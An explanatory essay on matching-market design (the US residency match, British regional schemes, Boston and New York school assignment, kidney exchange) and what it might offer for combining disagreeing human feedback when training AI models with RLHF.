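# School choice and kidney exchange as precedents for mechanism design in AI alignment

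## Matching systems, human feedback and the comparison between them

Matching systems assign people to places, or to one another, where prices cannot be used to decide who gets what. The best-known ones are in medicine and education. New doctors in the United States and the hospitals where they hope to train rank each other, and a central procedure uses the rankings to assign residencies. Boston and New York assign children to public schools using lists submitted by families. Kidney exchanges look for swaps among patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Economists, most prominently Alvin Roth, redesigned these systems. Roth shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Economics with Lloyd Shapley for research on matching and market design, according to his Stanford faculty profile, *Alvin E. Roth*. Kidney exchange now accounts for around 30 percent of US kidney transplants from living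 donors, according to the interview site Thought Economics. One of its designers said at a conference of American economists (NBER, 2023) that within a decade it was saving more than a thousand lives a year.

Developers of AI models face a problem similar to the one matching systems address. They collect judgments from many people who disagree, and must use them to produce a single model. Matching systems are a rare case of collective-decision theory put into public use, with careers and lives at stake, which raises the question of whether AI developers can borrow from them. What they could borrow depends on some ideas from economics and on how developers use human feedback.

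### Mechanisms and honest reports

A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome. In school assignment, the report is a family's ranked list of schools, and the outcome is a seat for each child. The school district sees only the list, which may not match what the family wants, and under some rules a shrewd family does better by submitting a false one. For example, if a family that lists a popular school first and doesn't get in would also lose its second choice, it may list the second choice first and leave its favorite off.

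Economists call a mechanism strategyproof when nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever others report. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the field, gives the condition as an inequality, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

$$u_i\big(F(t_i, s_{-i});\, t_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(F(s_i, s_{-i});\, t_i\big) \quad \text{for all } i,\ t_i,\ s_i,\ s_{-i}$$

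Here $F$ is the mechanism, $t_i$ is what participant $i$ really wants, $s_{-i}$ is everyone else's reports, and $u_i$ measures how good an outcome is for $i$. On the left $i$ reports honestly, and on the right $i$ reports something else, $s_i$. The last argument is the true preference $t_i$ on both sides, because lying doesn't change what $i$ wants.

The "for all" matters most because it requires the inequality to hold for every combination of reports that others might make, so a family doesn't need to guess what its neighbors will do. A weaker version requires only that honesty be the best strategy on average, given a shared estimate of what others want. A participant who doubts that estimate has a reason to work out whether misreporting would be better. Neither version guarantees a good outcome, since a district that ignored every list and assigned places by lottery would also be strategyproof.

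Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, restate the condition, adapting a 1990 result by Barberà and Peleg. A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when each participant gets her favorite item from a menu that depends only on the others' reports. Her own report only selects an item from that menu, so a false report can at best get her the same item as a true one.

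*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three evaluators rate an AI response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and suspects that the other two will give it a 6. If the final rating is the average, an honest report of 3 produces a 5, while a report of 0 produces a 4, which is closer to what she believes, so she gains by exaggerating. In menu terms, she can pick any average from 4 to about 7.3 given the other two ratings, and her honest report doesn't get her the best one. If the final rating is the median, the middle of the three ratings, the menu contains only a 6, so she gains nothing by misreporting.

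The median is strategyproof as long as each evaluator wants only to bring the final number close to her own. When the options don't lie on a single scale, a theorem from the 1970s rules out strategyproofness for nearly every voting rule anyone would want. Deferred acceptance, which holds places tentatively until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, is nevertheless strategyproof for doctors and pupils. This is partly because each of them receives their own place, whereas the three evaluators above share one rating and everyone who uses an AI model shares its behavior.

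### How human judgments train an AI model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people's recorded judgments favor. It starts with a language model that has already learned to write by predicting large amounts of text. The model first produces several responses to a prompt. A hired annotator then compares two of them and picks the better one by a criterion such as helpfulness.

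The third step turns the comparisons into a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual way to fit it, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

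If the scores are equal, $y$ wins half the time. If $y$ scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95 percent. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely.

In the fourth step the language model itself changes. Training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it began as:

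$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, and KL measures how far apart the two are. A larger $\beta$ gives the score more weight in training. Even a small difference in score between two responses can then shift a lot of probability toward the higher-scoring one, so a small error in combining judgments at the third step can become a large error in the finished model.

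If the annotators share one standard and merely make mistakes, the reward model averages out the noise. But if they disagree about what a good answer is, fitting one score to all of them combines their preferences as a vote would, and the developer has picked an aggregation rule, perhaps without noticing. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealized setting, where the comparisons cover every pair of responses and each response can take any score, the reward model ranks responses as the Borda count would. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting method that scores an option by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival.

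The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose five annotators rank four responses. Three rank them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, A beats B by 13 to 12. If one of B's supporters falsely ranks A last, A drops to 11 and B wins. In the inequality above, this false ranking is an $s_i$ that gives the annotator a better result than the truthful ranking.

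In real pipelines, unlike the idealized one, many developers reduce a split among annotators to a majority label before fitting a model, which amounts to a different voting rule. A real reward model also scores all responses through the same limited set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. A school district can publish its assignment rule, but an AI developer may be unable to state exactly which rule its annotators are taking part in. Without a written rule, annotators have little reason to trust a guarantee about it.

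Some developers rely on written principles for part of this work. In constitutional AI, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A language model uses them to criticize and revise its own responses, and a second model uses them to compare pairs of responses. Those comparisons then train the reward model. This reduces the need for annotators, but somebody still has to choose the principles. The people affected may disagree about those too, so the problem of combining views remains, but it now concerns the principles rather than single responses. Conitzer and colleagues quote the method's inventors, who say they chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

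### Who compares the two, and what they infer

Conitzer and colleagues make the general case for bringing collective-decision theory to AI in a position paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They ask who should give feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it, and they argue that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, is well placed to help with all three questions. They expect fairer systems, more accurate answers and "broader buy-in". They support the claim about accuracy with research on voting as a way to settle factual questions, but they cite nothing for buy-in. The body of the paper works from theorems and small invented cases like the three ratings. It never mentions school choice or the residency match, and it mentions kidneys only in two passing citations, one about how earlier studies recruited respondents and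 one about people's indecision when asked moral questions. These omissions don't count against the theory, but they leave the promise of buy-in resting on plausibility, when the matching systems could have supplied actual experience with winning people over or failing to.

The omission is a little surprising, because Conitzer and Freedman had both worked on kidney exchange. With three colleagues, they published a paper in 2020 on adapting an exchange's algorithm to human values. But in that paper the exchange is what needs aligning, and people's moral views about who should get a kidney are the input. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) belongs to the same line of work. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise test their methods on people's preferences over kidney allocation, along with data on charitable food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems.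 When kidney exchange appears in the alignment literature, it is quite likely to be a test case of this kind. Using it as a precedent instead means asking how the exchange got hospitals and patients to take part and tell the truth. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) addresses yet another question, because its participants are AI systems.

Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Social Choice*, treat matching as a precedent. They want their field, which studies collective decisions with the tools of computer science, to build and test more systems in the real world. RLHF is one of their examples of a practice the field could help. They argue that the standard approach to RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count and shares its weaknesses, such as that adding near-copies of an option can change the result. In a footnote, they place school choice and kidney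 exchange outside the field as they define it. They explain that work on these problems began in largely independent communities and was driven by concrete problems much more than in their own field, and they therefore call it a role model.

That inference is modest and, on the evidence they give, sound. Matching researchers started from a client with a problem and kept working until a system was running. AI researchers could do the same even if no theorem about school seats applied to chatbots. But the footnote weakens any stronger use of the precedent. If matching succeeded in a separate community that worked in a different way, its success is poor evidence that social choice theory in general is ready for deployment. None of the three success stories that Baumeister and colleagues pick from their own field (participatory budgeting, the selection of citizens' assemblies and a voting system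 for a blockchain) involves training an AI model.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson. A table in the paper groups kidney exchange, school choice, RLHF and engagement-maximizing recommender systems under "preferentist modeling of value", meaning methods that represent what people care about as a bare ordering of options. The paper grants that this approach is tempting for AI because it has already been used to design markets and democratic institutions. It objects that an ordering mixes values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and leaves out people's reasons. For example, two groups that disagree about free speech could argue and perhaps shift each other's views, but a preference ranking records only that they differ, as if it were a matter of taste.

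This objection seems stronger for some entries in the table than for others. The table lists harms such as endless scrolling on social media and trading bots that exploit loopholes, but none from a matching system. A patient's preference for a compatible kidney needs little interpretation. A family's ranking of schools may well reflect social pressure, but the family lives with the result and can be said to have chosen it. An annotator's click has to represent a view about how a model should treat millions of strangers, so the reasons it leaves out matter a good deal. The table can therefore also serve as a warning about the precedent, because the matching systems may have worked partly because the information they needed from people was simple.

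Delegation Risk Framework's web page *Mechanism Design for AI Safety* makes the most direct appeal to matching, listing kidney exchange and the US spectrum auctions as precedents. It draws two lessons from kidney exchange, that one large central pool beats many small ones and that a mechanism can work without money. The second is useful because much of the theory of honest reporting relies on payments. The page also calls top trading cycles, an algorithm in which participants trade what they hold around closed loops, strategyproof and efficient, but it loosely defines "efficient" as producing the most transplants. Economists usually mean something weaker, that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. An exchange can meet that standard and still produce fewer transplants than possible.

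Elsewhere auctions are the more usual model. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, warns that annotators may answer strategically if they think they will benefit, then teaches mechanism design through auctions and students grading each other's work. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat comparison labels as a mechanism design problem in which annotators choose both how much effort to make and whether to be truthful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that feedback "is elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed." All three works address incentives in feedback without relying on the history of school choice.

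Market designers have mostly worked on other topics. Speakers at a February 2026 conference, summarized in Stanford Data Science's *Market Design in the Age of AI*, covered data markets, algorithmic infrastructure, AI in research and the distribution of value. Novikov's survey puts market design in one section and language models and AI agents in another. *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, a 2020 white paper, gives a reason for caution about combining the two fields. It notes that classical theory deals with static, centralized and direct mechanisms, while the rules for AI systems will have to handle change, decentralization and partial information about what people want. A school match comes close to the classical description, since everyone submits a list and a computer assigns the seats in a single run. Feedback on AI models, by contrast, covers a tiny sample of the situations in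 which the models will later act.

People who say a matching system works may mean that participants can safely be honest, or that the people and institutions involved have accepted it. A system can have one of these properties without the other. Until 2005, Boston kept a school assignment rule that rewarded misreporting. An AI developer could draw one annotator at random and train the model to that person's taste. No annotator would gain by lying, but the public seems unlikely to accept the result.

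The matching precedents face two separate tests, and different evidence bears on each. The first is whether people who give feedback on an AI model can tell the truth without losing by it. This is partly a mathematical question, but it also depends on whether anyone has a reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues think misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots and expect it to grow as AI systems make more consequential decisions. The second test is whether those people, and the companies and governments that would have to adopt the mechanism, would agree to use it and abide by its results. That depends on how they see the mechanism, which a mathematical proof can't establish. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns that a perceived lack of fairness can break up cooperation.

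## The residency match and deferred acceptance

The residency match is the oldest of these systems, and it was created to fix the way hospitals hired new doctors. After medical school, American doctors complete their training in a hospital job, now called a residency. From about 1900, hospitals competed for good students by making offers a little earlier than their rivals. *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets* (Roth, 1991) reports that by 1944 they were hiring students two years before the job began. Hospitals agreed that this was too early, but any hospital that waited found the best students gone. According to *An invitation to market design* (Kominers, Teytelboym and Crawford, 2017), students accepted posts before they had explored the specialties, and many turned out to be ill-suited to their jobs.

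In 1945 the medical schools agreed to release no information about students before a fixed date. Hiring moved later, but the last stage became chaotic. A student with an offer from her third choice and a place on the waiting list at her second would hold the offer as long as she could. If she then declined it, the hospital's next candidates had often gone elsewhere. Hospitals therefore pressed for shorter deadlines, and by 1949 even 12 hours seemed too long. *What Have We Learned from Market Design?* (Roth, 2009) describes how some hospitals came to demand an answer on the spot, and how students and hospitals began to break agreements they had already made.

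The associations of hospitals, students and schools then agreed to try a clearinghouse. Students and hospitals would interview as before, but each would submit a ranked list, and a fixed rule would turn the lists into assignments. In 1951, Harvard medical students led by W. Hardy Hendren III opposed the first proposed rule because they believed it penalized anyone who ranked an ambitious post first, according to *Reflections on a Single Match* (2021). They won, and a different rule produced the first match in 1952. Participation was voluntary at every stage, yet until the mid-1970s about 95 percent of American medical graduates entered the match and took the job it gave them.

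### Deferred acceptance and stability

The 1952 rule turned out to be equivalent to deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described independently ten years later. Deferred acceptance has two versions, depending on which side makes the proposals. When students propose, each student first applies to her first-choice hospital. A hospital with ten positions holds the ten applicants it likes best and rejects the rest. A rejected student applies to the next hospital on her list, which compares her with the applicants it already holds and drops one of them if it prefers her. The held applications become jobs only when no rejected student has anywhere left to apply.

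Suppose three students and three hospitals with one position each have these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lakeside | City | Valley |
| Ben | City | Lakeside | Valley |
| Chloe | City | Lakeside | Valley |
| City | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| Lakeside | Chloe | Ana | Ben |
| Valley | Ana | Ben | Chloe |

Ana applies to Lakeside, which holds her application. Ben applies to City, which holds his. Chloe also applies to City, which prefers her and drops Ben. Ben then applies to Lakeside, which prefers Ana and rejects him. He applies next to Valley, which has a vacancy. So Ana goes to Lakeside, Chloe to City and Ben to Valley. The result would be the same if the students had taken their turns in any other order.

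This matching is stable, meaning that no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. Ben would rather be at City or Lakeside, but each of them has a student it prefers to him. Deferred acceptance produces a stable matching for any set of lists. If a student prefers some hospital to the one she got, she must have applied there earlier and been rejected. A hospital rejects an acceptable student only when it is holding a full set of applicants it likes better, and it replaces those only with applicants it likes better still, so it prefers every student it ends up with to her. Under an unstable rule, a student could learn from a few phone calls that a hospital she preferred also preferred her, and the two could ignore the match.

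### Who can safely be honest

If the hospitals propose instead, the same lists produce a different matching. City and Valley both make offers to Ana, and Lakeside makes one to Chloe. Ana keeps City's offer and declines Valley's, so Valley makes an offer to Ben. The resulting matching is also stable, but City and Lakeside now have their first choices, while Ana and Chloe have their second choices. Gale and Shapley proved that the student-proposing version gives every student the best job she could have in any stable matching, and that the hospital-proposing version favors hospitals in the same way.

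When students propose, a student can't get a better result than the one she gets by ranking hospitals in her true order, though some students evidently misreport anyway. Applying to a hospital that rejects her doesn't hurt her chances elsewhere, because the other hospitals judge a late applicant exactly as they would have judged her at the start. Ana's menu of possible results, described earlier, includes all three hospitals. She could get any of them by listing it alone, and her true ranking gets her the one she likes best. Valley is the only hospital Ben could get, whatever list he submitted, so he loses nothing by putting City first.

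Hospitals don't have this protection. Suppose City lists only Ana. It rejects Chloe, who goes to Lakeside and displaces Ana, who then applies to City. By leaving Chloe off its list, City gets its first choice instead of its second. This strategy is risky, because City would have ended up with nobody if Lakeside had preferred Ana to Chloe.

No other stable mechanism would solve the problem. Roth proved in 1982 that none can make honesty the best strategy for everyone, and the example shows why. Its lists allow only two stable matchings. If a mechanism picks the one the students prefer, City can submit its one-name list, which leaves the hospitals' preferred matching as the only stable one. If it picks the hospitals' preferred matching, Ana can force the students' preferred one by listing only Lakeside. The result is stronger when hospitals have several positions, because then no stable mechanism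 makes honesty the best strategy for all hospitals, even if the hospitals propose.

The match is thus a precedent for making honest reporting safe for one chosen group, not for everyone whose reports count. Kominers and colleagues give a good reason for choosing the doctors. A doctor goes through the match once and can't learn from experience how to play it, whereas hospitals take part every year.

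### The British regional schemes

A stable matching gives participants a reason to stay in the system. How much that matters to real hospitals and students is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from Britain. By the late 1960s, hospitals there were hiring medical students a year and a half before graduation. A Royal Commission recommended clearinghouses on the American model, but the American medical literature didn't explain in detail how the match worked, so the regions of the National Health Service devised their own rules. They introduced more than a dozen schemes, and Roth obtained precise descriptions of seven.

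Newcastle and Birmingham used almost the same rule. For each possible pairing, they multiplied the rank the student gave the consultant (the senior doctor supervising the post) by the rank the consultant gave the student, then filled posts starting with the lowest product. In one of Roth's examples, a consultant and a student rank each other third, for a product of 9. A second student ranks the same consultant first and the consultant ranks him sixth, for a product of 6, so the second student gets the post. The consultant and the first student both get their sixth choices.

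A student and a consultant could secure their match by agreeing beforehand to rank each other first, because the product of their rankings would then be 1, which always succeeds. Once some pairs do this, honest ranking works less well for everyone else, because they waste high rankings on people who are already taken. In Newcastle, shortly before the region gave up its scheme in 1981, students and consultants were naming only a first choice in up to 80 percent of cases. Birmingham's scheme failed three times. In both places, the clearinghouse had become a formality for the kind of private deals it was supposed to end.

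Edinburgh started with a similar rule in 1967 but replaced it two years later with deferred acceptance, and Cardiff adopted Edinburgh's version around 1971. Both schemes were still running when Roth wrote. Three of the five unstable schemes had collapsed. The other two, at Cambridge and the London Hospital, survived, but each served a single medical school where people knew one another. An organizer told Roth that refusing an assigned post would be "considered pretty bad form".

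The British evidence covers only seven schemes, and the regions differed in other ways. In *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, Kagel and Roth therefore recreated the problem in a laboratory. Each market had six people playing firms and six playing workers. A good partner was worth about $15 and a poor one about $5, and matching early cost $1 or $2. Firms could make only one offer per period, so those that waited risked missing out, and the players learned to match early. The experimenters then introduced either the Newcastle rule or the Edinburgh rule for anyone still unmatched in the last period. Early matching persisted under the Newcastle rule and gradually declined under the Edinburgh rule. The two groups were otherwise treated alike, so this result makes it much more likely that the rules caused the difference in Britain.

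Some stable systems have also failed. Kagel and Roth mention that Vancouver law firms left one in 1995 and that the dental specialty of periodontics left another in 1997. A stable match for gastroenterologists collapsed after a sudden change in the number of positions and wasn't restored for more than a decade. Stability evidently helps a system keep its participants, but it can't guarantee that they stay, and in a small community social pressure may have the same effect.

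### The redesign of the 1990s

By the mid-1990s, many students had lost confidence in the American match. The algorithm in use mostly had hospitals propose to applicants, and critics argued in a medical journal that it favored employers and that applicants might gain by ranking programs untruthfully. The American Medical Student Association and Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen took up these complaints. In the fall of 1995, the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs the match, commissioned a new algorithm. In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, Roth and Peranson (1999) explain how they designed and tested it.

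Accommodating couples was harder than reversing the direction of the proposals. As more women entered medicine, more couples wanted two jobs in the same area, and an earlier attempt to accommodate them had produced unstable results and driven many to look for jobs outside the match. A couple now ranks pairs of jobs. Suppose a hospital rejects Dan because it is holding Eve's application. Another hospital then drops Eve's husband, so the couple moves to the next pair on its list and Eve withdraws from the first hospital. That hospital now has a vacancy it would rather have filled with Dan. The proof of stability fails here because it assumes that a hospital loses an applicant only to gain a better one. With couples, a stable matching may not exist.

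The new algorithm repairs these instabilities as they arise. It adds applicants one at a time, and each applies to programs in order of preference. When someone withdraws from a program because of a partner, the algorithm marks the program and later returns to it, looking for applicants who would rather be there and whom the program would rather have. These applicants then apply again from the top of their lists. Repairs can trigger one another in a loop, so the software keeps a log to detect repetition. In tests on real lists from 1993 to 1995, such loops were rarest when couples entered after everyone else. About 4 percent of applicants were in couples, and the algorithm found a stable matching in every test.

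Roth and Peranson then ran the old and new algorithms on the lists from five past matches:

| Year | Applicants | Different result under new algorithm | Better off | Worse off | Could gain by shortening list, old algorithm (at most) | Could gain by shortening list, new algorithm (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
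| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

Over the five years, the switch would have changed the result for 91 of about 111,000 applicants, and 65 of those would have done better. To estimate how many applicants could gain by gaming, Roth and Peranson removed from each applicant's list the job the applicant had received and everything ranked below it. They restored the lists of those who didn't benefit and repeated the process until the results stopped changing. The figures in the last column are upper limits, and an applicant would have needed detailed knowledge of other people's lists to gain. They aren't all zero because couples and linked positions make the new algorithm only very nearly strategyproof for applicants. At most 18 to 36 of the more than 3,000 programs could have benefited from gaming the new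 algorithm in a given year, slightly more than the 12 to 23 under the old one.

The effects were small because applicants rank only the programs that have interviewed them. Roth and Peranson simulated markets with random preferences and no couples. When everyone ranked everyone, more than 90 percent of applicants got different jobs under the two versions once the market had 1,000 people on each side. With 15 interviews each and more than 10,000 applicants, fewer than 0.1 percent did. One objection is that participants had already gamed the lists from past matches, which would make the remaining opportunities look small. The simulations seem to answer this convincingly, because the true preferences are known and the effects are about the same size. But hospitals can then be honest with little risk because the market is large and the lists are short, and another system couldn't count on those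 conditions.

The change altered only about one result in a thousand, but it mattered to the applicants it affected, who might end up in Miami rather than Seattle. Student organizations lobbied hard for it, the NRMP's board adopted it unanimously in May 1997, and it first ran in March 1998. Roth and Peranson had posted progress reports on the internet throughout, because confidence was the main issue. The students seem to have cared about whom the rule favored as well as where it sent them. Developers who want people to accept a way of combining feedback may likewise find that people care about whom it favors as well as the results it gives them.

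Stability also limits what the organizers can achieve. Medical administrators asked for an algorithm that would send more residents to rural hospitals, which often have unfilled posts. In *Market Design and Maintenance*, Roth (2023) recalls telling them that this was impossible. In a market without couples, every stable matching fills the same positions, and a hospital with vacancies gets the same doctors in all of them. An authority that wants a different distribution has to change what doctors want, change how many posts exist, or give up stability.

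### The match today

The match has grown a good deal since the redesign and has run smoothly, apart from an antitrust suit that ended after Congress passed a law in 2004. NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) records 53,373 registered applicants, of whom 48,050 submitted ranked lists, and 44,344 positions, of which 93.5 percent were filled. The algorithm placed 38,354 people in first-year posts. It also handled 1,258 couples, with a match rate of 93 percent. Among seniors at American MD-granting schools, 93.5 percent got a first-year post, compared with only 56.4 percent of foreign citizens who had trained abroad.

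Most of the recent problems have arisen before applicants and programs submit their rank lists. Electronic forms made it easy to apply to many programs, but programs can't evaluate applications any faster. As others apply more widely, each application is less likely to succeed, so every applicant has a reason to send more. Many specialties have responded with preference signals, an idea borrowed from the job market for economists. Each applicant gets a limited number of signals to send to programs she is especially interested in, before those programs decide whom to interview.

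Each specialty chose how many signals applicants could send, and the first results, which Roth called largely anecdotal in 2023, suggest that the number matters. Where applicants had fewer than ten signals, programs paid attention to them but didn't hold a missing signal against an otherwise attractive candidate. Orthopedic surgery allowed 30, and program directors there said they wouldn't interview even a strong applicant who hadn't sent them one, so the limit on signals became close to a cap on applications.

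Another proposal, which the American Medical Association funded and promoted, would have filled half the positions in obstetrics and gynecology in a separate early match. This would have been unstable. If two applicants both ranked a program with two positions first, and the program ranked them as its top two, only one of them could get in early, and the other might be placed somewhere she liked less. Roth found this argument hard to get across. A simulation using preferences from earlier years seems to have ended the proposal by showing that it would harm many more applicants than it helped.

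Signals also show that deferred acceptance makes it safe for applicants to be honest only in the ranking itself. An applicant can rank her favorite program first at no risk, but a signal to a program that was never going to interview her is wasted, so she has to guess where it will help her most.

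## School assignment in Boston and New York

The residency match replaced a labor market that had visibly broken down, whereas school assignment in Boston seemed to work well. Every year the district ran families' ranked lists through a computer, and about 80 percent of applicants got the school they had put first. But the system gave families a reason to put a school they were likely to get first, even if they preferred another. New York's high schools had a problem more like that of hospitals in the 1940s, because tens of thousands of offers and replies had to be mailed in three rounds. New York switched to deferred acceptance in 2003 and Boston in 2005, with Roth among the advisers in both cities. Boston provides better evidence on honest reporting, while New York is more useful for judging the benefits of a central match.

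### The Boston mechanism

Boston introduced its rule in 1999, when it stopped using race in school assignment. Families could list up to five schools, and each school had a fixed order of priority. Children already at the school, or at one that fed into it, came first, followed by children with a sibling there and, for half of the seats, children who lived within walking distance. A lottery number broke ties.

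Under the Boston mechanism, each school first gives its seats, in order of priority, to the children who ranked it first, and those assignments are final. Schools with seats left then give them to unassigned children who ranked them second, then third, and so on. A child's priority therefore counts only against children who ranked the school in the same position. A girl who lives across the street from a school and has a brother there will lose a seat to a child with no connection to it if she ranks the school second and the other child ranks it first.

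Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each, and three students apply. The last two rows show the order in which X and Y admit students, and Z takes anyone.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | X | Y | Z |
| Student B | X | Y | Z |
| Student C | Y | X | Z |
| School X | A | B | C |
| School Y | B | C | A |

In the first step, A and B both apply to X, which takes A. C is the only student who ranked Y first, so Y takes C. In the second step, B's next choice is Y, where B has the highest priority, but Y is already full, so B ends up at Z. If B had ranked Y first, Y would have taken B instead of C. So B gains by misreporting, and the mechanism isn't strategyproof.

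Under deferred acceptance, school Y holds student C's application only tentatively. When school X rejects student B, B applies to Y, which prefers B and rejects C. C then applies to X, which keeps student A, so C ends up at school Z. B gets a place at Y while ranking the schools honestly.

B's place at Z under the Boston mechanism is also unstable. When a district sets the priorities, economists call this instability justified envy, which means that a child would prefer another school and that school has admitted someone with lower priority. The Boston mechanism closely resembles the rules that failed in Newcastle and Birmingham, but Boston schools could not make private deals with students as British consultants could. This may be why the mechanism never collapsed and instead harmed families.

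### Evidence from families' lists

Proving that families were gaming the mechanism was hard, because nobody can tell from a family's list whether it shows their true preferences. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes how district staff were skeptical when they first met the economists in October 2003. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the staff named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every family nearby ranked it first. The staff said of course not, because you can't get into the Lyndon without priority.

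The district then handed over its records. In the 2001–02 round, the Lyndon had 50 places. 151 families ranked it first, but only 45 ranked it second and 30 third. At the Quincy, another popular school, 187 families ranked it first and 35 second. The drop was proportionally much smaller across the other schools in the Lyndon's zone, from 839 first choices to 655 second choices. The gap between a school's first-choice and second-choice rankings was also about three larger for every four first-choice applicants it had beyond its capacity the year before.

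This pattern is suggestive, but families who rank schools honestly could produce some of it. A family might most want an excellent school far away and, after that, prefer the school nearby. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues acknowledge this in a longer version of the paper, where they report that 53.4 percent of kindergarten applicants ranked an oversubscribed school first and 35.7 percent ranked one second. They therefore looked for a choice that is a mistake whatever a family wants.

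A school is oversubscribed if more families rank it first than it has seats. Its seats all fill in the first step, so ranking it second always wastes that choice. It can also hurt the family's chances at their third choice, because children who ranked that school second get seats there before the family is considered. Of 15,135 applicants, 2,910 ranked oversubscribed schools first and second. Of those, 782 (27 percent) were unassigned, compared with about 6 percent of all applicants. If they had deleted their second choice, 63 of the 782 would have got a school on their list.

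That is only about 1 applicant in 240, and the count depends on a simulation that failed to reproduce about 7 percent of Boston's actual assignments. But it is a lower bound on the harm, since it includes only children who got none of their listed schools and would have got one without the wasted choice. If the 782 had deleted their first choice instead, 308 of them would have got a place. Some of those families may have thought their first choice worth the risk, so it isn't clear how many of the 308 to count as harmed.

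Some families understood the mechanism well. The West Zone Parents Group, which met to discuss school choice, suggested either ranking a less popular school first or ranking a popular school first and a "safe" one second. The district's own guide told parents to "consider choosing less popular schools". One parent wrote to the group in 2005 that the family really liked the Philbrick but would rank the Manning first because they lived in its walk zone.

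Other families seem to have had no such advice. The mistake was much more common at schools that admitted children from the whole city and had no neighborhood group behind them. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats, and 618 families ranked it first. Another 536 ranked it second and had no chance of getting in, because families who ranked it first filled every seat.

Pathak's *Market Design in Education* analyzes the Boston mechanism when some families strategize perfectly and the rest are honest. The outcome is a stable matching in which honest children lose their priority to strategic ones at every school except their first choice. An honest child can still gain, but only by displacing another honest child who ranked the school lower. Strategic families, at least in the outcome that suits them best, do no worse than under deferred acceptance, and some do better. The Boston mechanism thus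 moved places from honest families to strategic ones, which the superintendent cited as a reason to replace it. Some economists have since argued, however, that the mechanism can serve families better in other ways.

### Why stated first choices mislead

The economists ran the 2001–02 elementary school lists through the Boston mechanism and their two proposed replacements, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. The Boston mechanism gave 77.9 percent of children their stated first choice, compared with 73.7 percent under deferred acceptance and 74.1 percent under top trading cycles.

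Any rule that serves first choices before all others will score well on this measure, so the rule Boston was about to abandon looked like the best of the three. But families had already moved schools down their lists if they didn't expect to get in. A family that most wanted the Lyndon, but put a school that was easier to get into first and got it, would count as a success.

The example of the three students shows how badly the share of students who get the first choice on their list can mislead. Once B learns to rank Y first, the Boston mechanism assigns A to X, B to Y and C to Z, and the district can report that two of the three students got their first choice. Deferred acceptance with honest lists produces the same assignment, but only A is counted as getting a first choice. A developer who judged a method of combining feedback by how well the finished model satisfied the annotators' ratings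 would have the same problem if annotators had adapted their ratings to the method.

The economists worried that families would keep gaming the system out of habit for some years after a change, and they ran the simulation only to find out whether a new rule would do any harm in that time. The three figures are close, which suggests that it wouldn't. The simulation can't show how much families would gain once they could rank schools honestly, because it used lists from families who couldn't yet do so.

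### Top trading cycles

Top trading cycles lets children trade their priorities at schools. In each step, every child points to her favorite school among those with seats left, and every school points to the remaining child with the highest priority there. These links always form at least one closed loop of children and schools. Every child in a loop gets a seat at the school she points to and leaves. Each school in the loop then has one fewer seat, and the process repeats with the remaining children and schools.

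The example shows how this differs from deferred acceptance if A instead prefers Y to X. A then points to Y, Y points to B, B points to X, and X points to A. This forms a loop, so A gets Y and B gets X, which are their first choices, and C goes to Z.

Deferred acceptance would give A and B their second choices. A and C both apply to Y, which prefers C. A then applies to X and displaces B, B applies to Y and displaces C, and X rejects C, who goes to Z. C's application to Y prevents A and B from swapping but doesn't get C a better school. Deferred acceptance can therefore miss swaps that top trading cycles would make, though neither rule is better for every student in every case.

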